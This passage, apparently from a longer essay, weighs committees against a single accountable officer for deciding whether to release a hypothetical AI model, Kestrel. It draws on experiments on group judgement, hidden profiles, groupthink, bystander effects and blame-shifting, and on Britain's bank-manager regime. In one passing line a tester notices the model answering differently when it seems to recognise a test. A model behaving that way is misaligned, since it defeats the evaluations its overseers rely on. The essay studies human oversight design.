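Blinder was wrong about speed, at least by the measure he and Morgan used. Groups changed the interest rate an average of 2.30 quarters after the shock and individuals 2.45, a difference that could easily be chance. But this lag measures how much information people needed before acting. Blinder and Morgan did not time the discussions, although they were "quite certain" that groups took longer in the urn experiment. A safety committee may therefore need no more test results than an officer, yet still lose a day finding a time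 to meet. That delay could matter a lot during a break-in, though it hardly matters for a release planned months ahead.

The voting rule made almost no difference. Groups that needed unanimity scored 88.6 in the interest-rate game, and groups that needed a majority scored 88.0. Once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along at once, even though they had little to lose by holding out. This casts doubt on the calculation in which any one of five judges can stop a model, because it assumes that a lone objector will hold out against four colleagues.

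Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, economists at the Bank of England, ran a similar game with 170 students at the London School of Economics (*Committees Versus Individuals*, 2005). The students played four rounds alone, eight in committees of five and then four more alone. In the committee rounds, each student entered a vote and the computer adopted the middle one. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. Individuals averaged only 51 even in the last four rounds, after 12 rounds of practice.

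Some of the gain came from taking the middle vote, which limits the damage one or two students can do by playing badly. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute the rest to students learning from each other's votes, and the weakest players improved most.

The best member of each committee, judged by all the individual rounds, averaged 65, and committees scored only slightly higher. When the researchers judged players by the last four rounds alone, committees did not beat their best member. A company that could identify its best judge of risk might therefore do as well by leaving the decision to that person. Lombardelli and colleagues reply that it is hard to know beforehand who the best judge is. It is probably harder still in an AI company, where major decisions are few and a mistaken approval may do no visible harm for years.

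The spread of scores may be the better argument for committees. Some individuals scored far below zero, while the worst outlying committee score was −1.8. If one very bad decision could outweigh a hundred good ones, it makes sense to care more about the worst result than the average.

Discussion did not help the committees, which averaged 67 points when they could discuss their votes and 69 when they could not. In a later version of their experiment, reported in *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan found that groups without a designated leader did at least as well as groups with one, and that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. The small difference between group sizes suggests that a company should not expect much from doubling the size of its committee.

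The experiments are good evidence that groups reduce ordinary errors of judgement, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. The students played the games many times, learned their score within minutes and all wanted the same thing. The people deciding whether to release Kestrel may never learn whether they were right, and some may want to launch it for reasons unrelated to safety.

### The fact that only one person knows

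The students in the interest-rate games all saw the same figures, so they had no new facts to tell each other, which may be why talking did not help. A company usually sets up a safety committee because its members know different things, so discussion ought to matter more there.

Suppose three committee members have all read the same two reassuring results about Kestrel, and each also knows of one worrying result that the other two have not seen. Each member has two reasons to release the model and one to hold it back, so all three vote for release. But between them they have three worrying results and only two reassuring ones. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the same example with evidence about a suspect's guilt. The vote produces the wrong verdict, which the group could avoid by sharing all its evidence. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because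 the best choice is clear only when people combine what they know.

Groups are bad at pooling information that only some members have. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students at Miami University to choose a student president from three imaginary candidates. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. Students read about the candidates, noted their own preference and then met in groups of four to decide.

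In some groups, every student read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the others, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Each of the four students read a different two, so together they still knew all eight. They also knew that the other students might have information they lacked. Only 18% of these groups chose A. About 23% of their members had preferred A beforehand, so they seem to have gained nothing from meeting. In one version of the experiment, discussion raised support for B from 61% to 75%.

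Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. One is that people tend to argue for the choice they already prefer. The other is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a 30% chance of remembering and mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four members has a 76% chance of being mentioned, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. The group therefore spends much of the discussion on what everybody already knew, even though nobody is trying to conceal anything.

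Later experiments found much the same. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when each member had only some of the information than when everyone had all of it. Larger groups tended to talk for longer and spend a greater share of the discussion on what everyone already knew.

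A committee therefore needs more than a thorough discussion. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their time on the facts they had in common, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. At Kestrel's company, an hour on the summary everyone has read may improve the decision less than five minutes with the tester who noticed that the model answered differently when it seemed to recognise a test.

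Some evidence is more encouraging for a committee of colleagues. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave small groups a case to solve. When some members had clues that others lacked, groups that included people who knew each other were most likely to identify the right suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. The acquaintances pooled their information, while the strangers mostly added up their opinions. People who know each other may find it easier to mention something that nobody else has noticed.

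A committee can also ask someone to argue against the favoured choice. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, and the benefit may shrink when the crucial information is harder to uncover. Anthropic's internal criticism of risk reports and the written dissent in OpenAI's training guidelines have a similar purpose. Both put objections in writing, which should help because nobody has to remember them in the meeting. But a dissenter who has read only the official assessment can't report a fact that the assessment leaves out.

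### Groupthink

A cohesive group may also fail because its members seek agreement instead of weighing the evidence. The psychologist Irving Janis called this groupthink. He set out the idea in a 1972 book, *Victims of Groupthink*, and revised it ten years later. His best-known example was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers had approved despite private doubts.

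According to Janis, groupthink is most likely when a close-knit group has organisational faults and its members are under stress. The faults include isolation from outside opinion, a leader who states a preference early, members with similar backgrounds, and no proper procedure for examining the options. A deadline or a recent failure can cause the stress.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and assume their cause is moral. They explain away warnings and hold a low opinion of their opponents. People with doubts keep quiet, so everyone believes the others agree. Members put pressure on anyone who objects, and some take it upon themselves to shield the group from unwelcome information.

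The result is a poor decision process. In Janis's account, as summarised in an article in The Psychologist, the group considers only a few options, ignores new information about the risks of the one it has chosen, and makes little use of experts. It is also so confident of success that it makes no plans for failure.

The theory became much more popular than the evidence for it justified. People used it to explain Watergate, Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Yet Montgomery College's *Groupthink* reports that fewer than two dozen studies examined groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998. Janis relied on case studies, where investigators who already know that a decision ended badly can mistake ordinary agreement for a symptom of groupthink. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* calls this general problem outcome bias, the tendency to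 judge a decision by its result instead of by what people knew when they made it.

In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues ran one of the more careful tests of Janis's groupthink theory, using historians' accounts of decisions by political leaders. Their results broadly supported Janis's judgments about which decisions were made well and which were made badly, and they linked groupthink to faults in how the group was organised. But they did not find that close-knit groups or stressful situations made groupthink more likely, which is a serious problem for Janis's theory because it starts from cohesion.

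Reviews of the research on groupthink have been lukewarm. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, examined historical cases and laboratory tests and concluded that the theory had "considerable heuristic value", meaning that it had prompted useful research, which is a weaker claim than saying it was correct. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, used the theory's history to draw lessons about how psychologists should evaluate a theory. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables, with mixed results.

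Groups do sometimes suppress doubts. The students who gave way once three or four others agreed show how easily people go along with a majority. But the evidence is weak for Janis's complete theory, in which certain conditions produce symptoms that lead to failure, so a company shouldn't assume that a friendly committee is dangerous. The part of the theory about organisational faults is more credible, and those faults are easier to correct than friendship.

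### A committee of colleagues

Members of a company's safety committee are much less independent than the voters in Condorcet's theorem. They usually read the same assessment. They work for the same employer, hold many of its beliefs about AI and often own stock in it. They may also have spent months hearing from colleagues that the launch is important.

A shared assessment can mislead the members in either direction, since the tests might exaggerate the danger as easily as understate it, but shared equity mostly favours release. If equity makes each member a little less willing to object, a majority vote will not average out the bias, because they all share it. Suppose it lowers each member's chance of objecting to an unsafe model from 70% to 55%. A five-member committee deciding by majority would then miss about 41% of unsafe models, up from 16%, even if the members judged every case independently.

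Discussion can strengthen this kind of bias. Lombardelli and colleagues cite older psychological experiments in which groups became more extreme in the direction most members already favoured, partly because they heard more arguments on that side. A committee that mildly favours releasing Kestrel at the start of a meeting may strongly favour it by the end without having learned anything new.

Several of the organisational faults that Janis described are also plausible in an AI company. Much of the evidence is secret, which limits outside criticism, and launch dates create pressure. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have some reason to want to please the executive who appoints them. But the frameworks require tests, written assessments and formal recommendations, which is more procedure than Kennedy's advisers had for the Bay of Pigs. Whether this is enough depends on details that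 outsiders rarely see, such as who speaks first in the meeting.

The most useful new member is probably an outside evaluator who runs different tests, rather than another employee who reads the same report. Such an evaluator can be wrong for different reasons, and so comes closer to the independent judge that the theorem requires. An evaluator who only comments on the company's own tests gives a useful second opinion, but any faults in those tests can mislead them too.

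### Does a lone officer escape these problems?

A lone officer does not need anyone's agreement and has no majority to conform to. The officer can act on a worrying fact from one tester, even if every other adviser thinks it unimportant. In a committee, that tester might need to persuade two more people.

But the officer depends on the same staff for information. If Kestrel's assessment rests on a faulty test, it will mislead the officer as easily as the committee. The officer can also miss a hidden profile, because advisers who meet beforehand to prepare a joint recommendation may leave out facts that only one of them knows. The officer will then receive a confident summary with no sign that anything is missing. In the student-president experiment, most individuals with partial information chose the wrong candidate before any discussion. Groupthink can occur among the advisers too, especially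 if they know what the officer hopes to hear.

An officer's error rate also depends on how they use advice, so naming one person as the decision-maker does not determine it. Suppose the five independent judges from earlier advise an officer. If the officer always follows the majority, the company releases 16% of unsafe models, the same as with a committee. If the officer stops a model whenever any adviser objects, the company releases 0.2% of unsafe models but holds back two-thirds of its safe ones. If the officer ignores the advisers and judges no better than any one of them, the company releases 30% of unsafe models.

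The officer does have one practical advantage in being able to question advisers separately, before they hear each other's opinions. This keeps their judgements more independent, and a question such as "what do you know that isn't in the report?" may bring out a fact that a meeting would have missed. A committee can do much the same by having each member write down a verdict, and any facts the others may not know, before the discussion starts. The Bank of England experiment suggests that this would lose little, since the committees that voted without speaking did just as well as the ones that talked.

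## Does sharing a decision make each person less careful?

In the earlier calculation, a committee of five released 16% of unsafe models and a lone officer released 30%. This assumes that each member examines Kestrel as carefully as the officer would, but a member who expects four colleagues to read the risk assessment may read it less closely. If each member's chance of objecting to an unsafe model fell from 70% to 61%, the committee would release as many unsafe models as the officer. If the members also shared their mistakes half the time, a fall to 64% would be enough.

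When several people share a decision, each may feel less responsible for it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. People also use the term when each person does less work or is harder to blame. The three often occur together, but not always. A committee member may feel fully responsible and still read only the summary, because she assumes the committee's virologist has checked the rest. Another may read every page, yet nobody can blame him for a mistaken approval because the minutes record only that the committee agreed.

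### Waiting for somebody else to act

In the best-known experiment on the subject, Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each New York University student alone in a small room to talk with other students over an intercom. One of the others mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he seemed to have one. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four more people were listening. All the other voices were recordings.

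| Other people thought to be listening | Students tested | Reported the seizure before the voice cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from Darley and Latané. If each of *n* people helps with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. Each student was much less likely to help when four others seemed to be listening, but the chance that at least one of five such students helped would have been about the same as for one student alone. The five would have been slower, though. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone students had acted, but none of those who thought four others were listening had done so.

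One person's report was enough to get help, much as one objection is enough to stop a model when every committee member has a veto. A majority vote requires more people to act. If three of five people had to act, and each independently did so 31% of the time, enough of them would act only 18% of the time.

Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students who thought others were listening said this hadn't affected them, so a company probably can't find out whether sharing a decision makes its committee members less careful by asking them. The experiment doesn't show why the students held back. They may have felt less responsible, expected less blame, or assumed that somebody else had already gone for help.

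Later research has narrowed the finding. A 2011 meta-analysis of bystander experiments by Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect when the situation was dangerous, an attacker was present or helping carried a physical risk, according to *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* makes the stronger claim that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, and that the presence of others can even make people more likely to help. It also cites a study of security-camera footage from three countries, in which somebody intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

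These exceptions are only mildly reassuring about safety committees. A street fight is obviously an emergency, whereas a weak test on page 90 of Kestrel's assessment is easy to overlook. Committee members also know which colleague is the expert. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to attempt a rescue when they knew somebody more competent was present. Darley and Latané saw no such effect when one of the voices claimed hospital experience, but they tried this on only five students.

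### Agreeing to harm in a group

A committee that approves an unsafe model helps to cause harm, whereas bystanders only fail to prevent it. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested whether people are more willing to cause harm in a group in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. Each participant could take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or give up the money and save the mouse. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were unsuitable for the research they had been bred for, and that the laboratory would have killed them all if not for the experiment.

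In one experiment, people could receive €10 by agreeing to the killing of mice. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% agreed. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Group members chose at the same time, and one agreement was enough to kill all eight mice. In the groups, 58.6% of people agreed, and all the mice were killed.

Under this rule, nearly all the mice would have died even if people in groups had behaved exactly as they did alone, because all eight members would have refused in fewer than one group in a hundred. The rise from 46.0% to 58.6% is therefore better evidence than the death of every mouse that deciding in a group changed people's behaviour, but it is fairly modest. Falk and colleagues found a larger rise when they replaced the mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Alone, 39.7% of people kept €10 for themselves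 instead of donating, compared with 58.3% in groups.

Falk and colleagues attribute the rise to the lower chance that one person's choice decides the outcome. Refusing the €10 saved the mice only if the other seven people refused too. Participants who thought this unlikely were much more willing to take the money, though about 18% of those who were certain that their refusal would save nothing still refused.

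When participants faced the charity choice a second time, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups but by less than one point among people deciding alone. Group members had greatly overestimated their influence at first, and then learned that their group had lost the donation. Members of a safety committee could similarly come to believe that their individual votes matter little after a long run of approvals in which one objection would have changed nothing.

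### How often does one vote decide?

Most committees don't let a single member approve a model, so a careful member would have more power than a careful participant in the mouse experiment. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, a member's vote is decisive when the other four split evenly. If those four each vote yes independently with probability 0.7, the member's chance of being decisive is 6 × 0.7² × 0.3², or about 26%, compared with 100% for a sole decider.

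| Who decides? | Each other member approves 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of three | 50% | 42% | 18% |
| Majority of five | 38% | 26% | 5% |
| Majority of nine | 27% | 14% | 0.5% |
| All five must approve | 6% | 24% | 66% |

Falk and colleagues' model shows how this could affect a vote. Suppose a member gets a private gain of 1 from voting yes, whatever the outcome, and would bear a moral burden of *c* if her vote caused harm from an unsafe release. Her vote causes the harm only if it is decisive, which has probability *p*. If she cares only about consequences, she votes yes when *p* × *c* is at most 1. A sole decider therefore approves only if the moral burden is no greater than the gain, while a member with a 26% chance of being decisive approves even if the burden is 3.8 times the gain.

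This reasoning works only if the gain comes from the vote itself, as the €10 did. A member's shares in the company rise in value only if Kestrel is launched, so a small chance of being decisive reduces the expected gain and the expected harm by the same proportion. Sharing the decision matters more for rewards that don't depend on the result, such as the chief executive's goodwill or the time saved by not reading the assessment.

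The calculation also leaves out persuasion. A member who finds a faulty test can show it to the others and change several votes, so careful reading may have much more influence than a single vote does. The harm from an unsafe model could also be so large that even a 5% chance of preventing it would justify the weekend's reading.

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority raises the chance that a member's vote is decisive from 5% to 66% if each of the other four members approves 90% of the time, but it makes almost no difference if each approves 70% of the time. Unanimity also lets a single objection block approval, so nobody can excuse an approval by saying that objecting would have been pointless. But members may still make the bystander's mistake and approve without reading closely because they expect somebody else to object if there is a real danger.

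### The problem of many hands

Suppose Kestrel does help somebody make a weapon, after a tester chose a weak test, an adviser failed to notice, and five committee members approved the release. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, uses the term "the problem of many hands" for cases like this, where so many people contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different parts of it. For example, the tester might be responsible for choosing the weak test and the adviser for not noticing that it was weak.

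In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) prefers to judge each person by asking whether their act or omission helped to cause the harm, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. Ignorance is a poor excuse for a committee member who could have read the assessment but didn't. Thompson argues against automatically blaming whoever is in charge, and also against blaming only the organisation, because that makes its members either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

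Thompson also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. If it excused one person, it would excuse everyone, and nobody would be responsible. His test is whether the act would have been necessary for the harm if nothing else had been enough to cause it. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, former finance chief of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as saying that if he had refused to go along, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

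AI companies make a similar argument when they point out that rivals' models are just as dangerous. This may be a good reason to release a model, because the extra harm may be small. But on Thompson's view, it doesn't relieve a company, or the people who approved the release, of responsibility for harm their model causes.

Thompson proposes deciding in advance who must watch for faults in the organisation and either correct them or recommend changes. These overseers should be independent and well informed, though the two requirements conflict, because people often learn about an organisation by working closely with those they are supposed to watch. He admits that this involves more people, but each overseer has a defined duty, so it is clear whom to blame for neglecting it.

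Such a remedy depends on knowing who did what. Thompson criticises the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to assign individual blame and using phrases such as "Information was not shared". A reader who wanted to prevent a repetition could not tell which job needed to change. He thinks an inquiry needs to establish which individuals made which decisions, though he doesn't think it must always publish their names.

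### What people gain by sharing a decision

One benefit of sharing responsibility is that it can make a distressing choice easier to bear. Patients and relatives, for example, tend to prefer that a family decides together about treatment at the end of life, unless the patient has chosen one person to do it. Sharing responsibility may also help people recover from a bad result.

*Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* (El Zein and Bahrami, 2020) describes two online experiments, with 125 and 496 participants. In each round, participants decided whether to choose between two lotteries alone or to cast one of five votes in a group. The other four votes came from people who had played earlier. Participants who had just done badly alone were more likely to join a group for the next round.

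After a bad result from a choice they had made alone, participants also chose less well in the next round, paying less attention to which lottery was worth more on average. This did not happen after a bad result in a group whose majority had agreed with them. An officer who has just approved a harmful model may judge the next one less well, while a committee might cope better.

However, the same experiments offer evidence of carelessness. When participants voted in a group, the expected value of the lotteries and the regret they might feel influenced their choices less. El Zein and Bahrami suggest that some may have joined a group to save effort. Since participants chose when to join, they may also have done so when they were already tired or bored, in which case the group did not make them careless.

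Too much responsibility can also distort judgement. University of Zurich's *Deciding for others* describes research in which responsibility for other people made participants less confident, though no less competent. An officer who lost confidence in this way might hold back safe models. The university suggests sharing accountability. It also suggests writing down the reasons for a decision, which would make it harder for others to judge the decision with hindsight.

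### Passing the blame to one person

Giving the decision to one person makes that person easier to blame, but it may also help everyone else avoid blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied this in *Shifting the Blame*, using a four-player game in Zurich. One player, the decision-maker, could divide 20 points equally, or give 9 points each to herself and a second player and leave 1 each for the other two. She could also delegate the choice to the second player, who could not refuse. One of the remaining two could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

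Decision-makers who chose the unequal split themselves received an average punishment of 4.27 points. When they delegated and the delegate chose it, their average punishment fell to 1.31 points, while the delegate's was 3.96. When punishment was possible, 56% of decision-makers delegated, compared with 17% when it was not.

The players who had lost out also did not learn to blame the delegator more. In a version with ten rounds, punishment stayed much the same while delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. In another version, the decision-maker could not choose the unequal split directly, so delegating was the only way to get it. Even then, her average punishment was just 1.53 points.

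OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive designate someone else to make the final decision on a release. If the release went wrong, the delegate might take most of the blame, even if the chief executive had chosen the delegate and set the launch date. A board that appoints a safety officer could avoid much of the blame in the same way. To also hold the others accountable, the record would need to include who appointed the officer, what resources the officer had and who pressed for the launch.

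Outsiders sometimes resent an obvious attempt to shift blame. In *Shifting Blame*, Garofalo describes an experiment in which either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced how much money people would receive. When there was room to shift blame, people punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more for an unfair decision if the spokesperson announced it. Delegation protects people better, perhaps because a delegate makes the decision, while a spokesperson only announces it.

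### Which features of a committee cause the problem?

If a committee's minutes record only that it was satisfied, nobody can tell later who relied on a faulty test or who had doubts. The committee can still seek agreement, but its minutes should record how each member voted and why.

Keeping votes secret is useful until everyone has voted. Falk and colleagues also ran a version of the charity experiment in which people chose in turn, knowing what earlier members had chosen. Once one person had given up the group's donation, about 95% of those who followed also took the money. A committee member who hears that three colleagues have already approved Kestrel may similarly see little point in reading on. This is another reason to have members write down their verdicts before the discussion starts.

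Permanent secrecy is harder to defend because careless members can't be identified and blamed. But it protects members who object from an executive who wants to launch and can remove them from the committee. A reasonable compromise would be to show the names to the board but not to that executive.

The lack of a named chair matters mainly if nobody else has to check that the work has been done. In Blinder and Morgan's experiment, groups without a leader did at least as well as groups with one. A chair who only runs the meeting would not stop five people from each assuming that another had read the biology results. Somebody needs the job of assigning every part of the assessment to a named reader and refusing to hold the vote until each reader has reported.

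A large committee that decides by majority gives each member less reason to be careful, but having several members is not itself the problem. Discussion is not a problem either, provided members have done their own reading first. At Kestrel's company, the virologist could sign the biology section and a second named member could check how many attempts the testers had allowed. If neither had done so, the chair would know before the vote.

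## Does naming one accountable person improve the decision?

A virologist who signs the biology section of Kestrel's assessment becomes easier to blame if the section is wrong. Many people assume she will also read it more carefully, and much of the case for an accountable officer depends on that assumption. Psychologists have tested it for decades, and Britain has relied on it in regulating bank executives since 2016.

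### When having to explain a decision helps

Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) reviews experiments in which people made judgments and choices they expected to have to justify. Accountability reduced some biases, had no effect on others and made some worse. It helped most when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain how they reached it to an audience whose views they didn't know. It also helped if the audience was well informed, wanted an accurate answer and had a legitimate reason to ask.

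In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and called the useful kind "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People who don't know what their audience thinks have to imagine objections from several directions, one of which may change their minds. Those who do know can simply agree, and those who have already committed themselves tend to spend the extra effort defending what they did.

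Even the useful kind of accountability mainly makes people try harder. According to Lerner and Tetlock, it does little to prevent mistakes caused by lacking a particular skill, so an officer who has never studied virology will not spot a weak virology test by trying harder. Accountability can also lead people to give weight to irrelevant facts, perhaps because they don't want to be accused of ignoring something.

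### An officer who knows what the chief executive wants

Suppose Kestrel's safety officer reports to a chief executive who has told the whole company that she hopes to launch in March. The officer knows which decision she would prefer. Approving the launch will take little explanation, but refusing it will take a case strong enough to withstand her objections. Even an honest officer might therefore search for flaws in the test that produced the alarming biology score and barely examine the reassuring cyberattack test.

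*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment that found something similar among advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Choosing an advertisement is very different from judging a biological risk, but the participants were professionals doing a version of their own job, so the result is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the laboratory setting.

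Publishing the officer's name would not solve this problem, because the officer would still have to answer to the chief executive. Adding an audience whose reaction the officer cannot predict would help more. The board could, for example, promise that an outside reviewer will question the officer about Kestrel, and choose the reviewer only after the officer has written down the reasons for the decision. The board has to make this promise before the officer forms a view, because an officer who hears of the review afterwards will probably just prepare a better defence of that view.

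A second approval is harder to judge fairly than the first. Suppose the officer approves a model called Kestrel in March and has to decide on Kestrel 1.1 in June, when a new test suggests that the March biology test was too easy. Stopping Kestrel 1.1 would come close to admitting that releasing Kestrel was a mistake. A committee member who voted for Kestrel would also feel pressure to defend that decision, but an officer who approved it alone would feel more. The company could reduce this pressure by having someone else review new evidence about models the officer has already approved.

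### Judging the result or the reasoning

Outcome accountability, which means judging an officer by results, is appealing because results are hard to fake. It works fairly well for someone who makes many similar decisions and soon sees the results. An officer who approves frontier models tends to make few decisions, which differ from one another, and to wait longer to see how they turn out.

Suppose the officer approves twenty models, each with a one in two thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. If the benefits justify a risk of at most one in ten thousand, as in the earlier example, every approval is a mistake. Yet there is about a 99% chance that none of the models causes a catastrophe, in which case a board that looked only at results would conclude that the officer had decided well.

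Outcome accountability can also encourage defensive choices, meaning those that are easiest to excuse if things go wrong. The officer has a reason to hold back safe models if the board punishes incidents and never asks about needless delays, and a reason to approve doubtful ones if it counts missed launch dates. People who must answer for the result may also stick with a decision that is going badly, hoping it will still work out.

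Process accountability, which means judging an officer's reasoning rather than the outcome, avoids some of this because the officer can defend a well-reasoned decision even if it ends badly. Its weakness is that extensive documentation is easier to produce than good reasoning.

### Britain's named bank managers

The largest real-world test of individual accountability is Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run it. The PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The regime took effect for banks in March 2016, and the regulators later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

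A parliamentary commission had proposed the idea in 2013, after the financial crisis, arguing that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the commission's complaint that senior bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making".

Under the regime, a bank needs the regulators' approval before it appoints its most senior executives, its board chair or the chairs of its main board committees. Each of these people has a statement of responsibilities setting out what they must answer for, and the bank keeps a map of how the responsibilities fit together. Some duties, such as the bank's approach to outsourcing, must belong to at least one named senior manager. The certification part of the regime covers a larger group of less senior staff,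 and the bank must check every year that they are fit for their jobs.

A manager with a statement of responsibilities must take reasonable steps to ensure that their area complies with the rules, including when delegating work, but the statement does not make them liable for everything that goes wrong there. After a failure, the regulators therefore have to ask what the manager knew, checked and did, which is a form of process accountability.

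The regime names one person for each area of the business, and the board keeps its collective responsibility for the whole. An AI company that copied it would write several statements of responsibility for Kestrel. The safety officer might answer for whether the risk assessment was adequate, the head of training for whether the testers had the final version of the model, and the chief executive for the launch date. Nobody could then claim that the safety officer was responsible for everything related to safety.

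### What the regulators measured

The PRA's 2020 evaluation was favourable. Of the senior managers who answered its survey, 94% thought the regime had meaningfully improved the behaviour of regulated financial institutions, and 96% of firms agreed. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered roughly 120 firms, less than a tenth of those the PRA regulates. Sample size seems the smallest of the survey's three problems, since 120 well-chosen firms could give a fair picture of 1,500. The second is that a regulator was asking firms whether its own rules worked, and the PRA itself advised some caution about the survey for this reason. The third is that the question was about the industry's behaviour in general, so a manager could sincerely answer yes without being able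 to name one decision that the regime had changed.

The best independent evidence in the evaluation comes from the Banking Standards Board, an industry body that surveyed bank staff. In 2016, 58% agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and by 2019 the figure was 66%. Employees' opinion of their leaders had improved, but the survey covered a widening group of staff and had no comparison group of banks outside the regime, and memories of the financial crisis were fading. The evidence on pay was weaker still. Between 2014 and 2018, banks and insurers reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut somebody's bonus, but the PRA could not show that the regime had added to these cuts.

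These figures suggest that managers know more clearly what they must answer for, which is a necessary first step and may be valuable in itself, but they do not measure whether banks made better decisions. Firms gave examples of practical improvements, such as better handovers between senior staff. The industry association's survey, described in UK Finance's *SMCR*, also found that managers understood how the regulators could hold them accountable. However, some respondents thought the regime had encouraged firms to concentrate on recording decisions instead of looking at their culture more broadly, much as one would expect from the psychology.

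### Few cases, and a lighter regime

Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. The PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers in about four and a half years, or about one a year for every 2,200 of the approximately 7,850 senior manager roles. It called the number of reports modest. It had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, and the cases it had finished mostly concerned conduct from before the regime began. In the year to September 2020, firms withdrew 98 applications to appoint senior managers, but the PRA had never formally rejected one.

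The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers by April 2022, according to *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes. Few finished cases could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that firms prefer to let people leave quietly, and the figures don't show which. But they suggest that any effect on behaviour came mostly from managers knowing the responsibilities they had accepted, because the chance of punishment in a given year was very small.

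In July 2025, the government and the regulators opened consultations with the shared aim of halving the regime's burden on firms. Firms with many certified staff told the Treasury that the annual checks meant thousands of assessments, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. The regulators published their first changes in April 2026, to areas such as criminal record checks, references and statements of responsibilities. Most took effect on 24 April, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026).

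The larger changes need legislation. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government said it would remove the certification rules from statute and let the regulators design a more flexible replacement. It also plans to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval, and to move the detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities from statute into the regulators' rulebooks. The bill containing these changes had its second reading in the House of Lords on 8 June 2026 (Hansard's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate* (2026)).

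The government wants to cut the paperwork around named managers, especially the yearly checks on staff below them, while keeping the managers accountable. A manager whom a firm appoints by notification would have the same duties as any other. The government's main motive was economic growth, so the reforms are weak evidence of which parts of the regime improved decisions. They do show that ten years of complaints about the burden had not persuaded ministers to stop naming people.

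### TSB's computer migration

The case of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, shows how the regime worked in a go or no-go decision. The bank ran on computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's system, which Sabadell's computing subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Going back would be practically impossible once the data had moved, so the decision resembled the release of an AI model more than most banking decisions do.

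TSB's move had a clearly named owner. Chief information officer Carlos Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered designing and managing it. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) on his case, he was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, and the bank's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the move would disrupt services. Before joining TSB he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so he knew the supplier well but was supposed to check the work of his former organisation.

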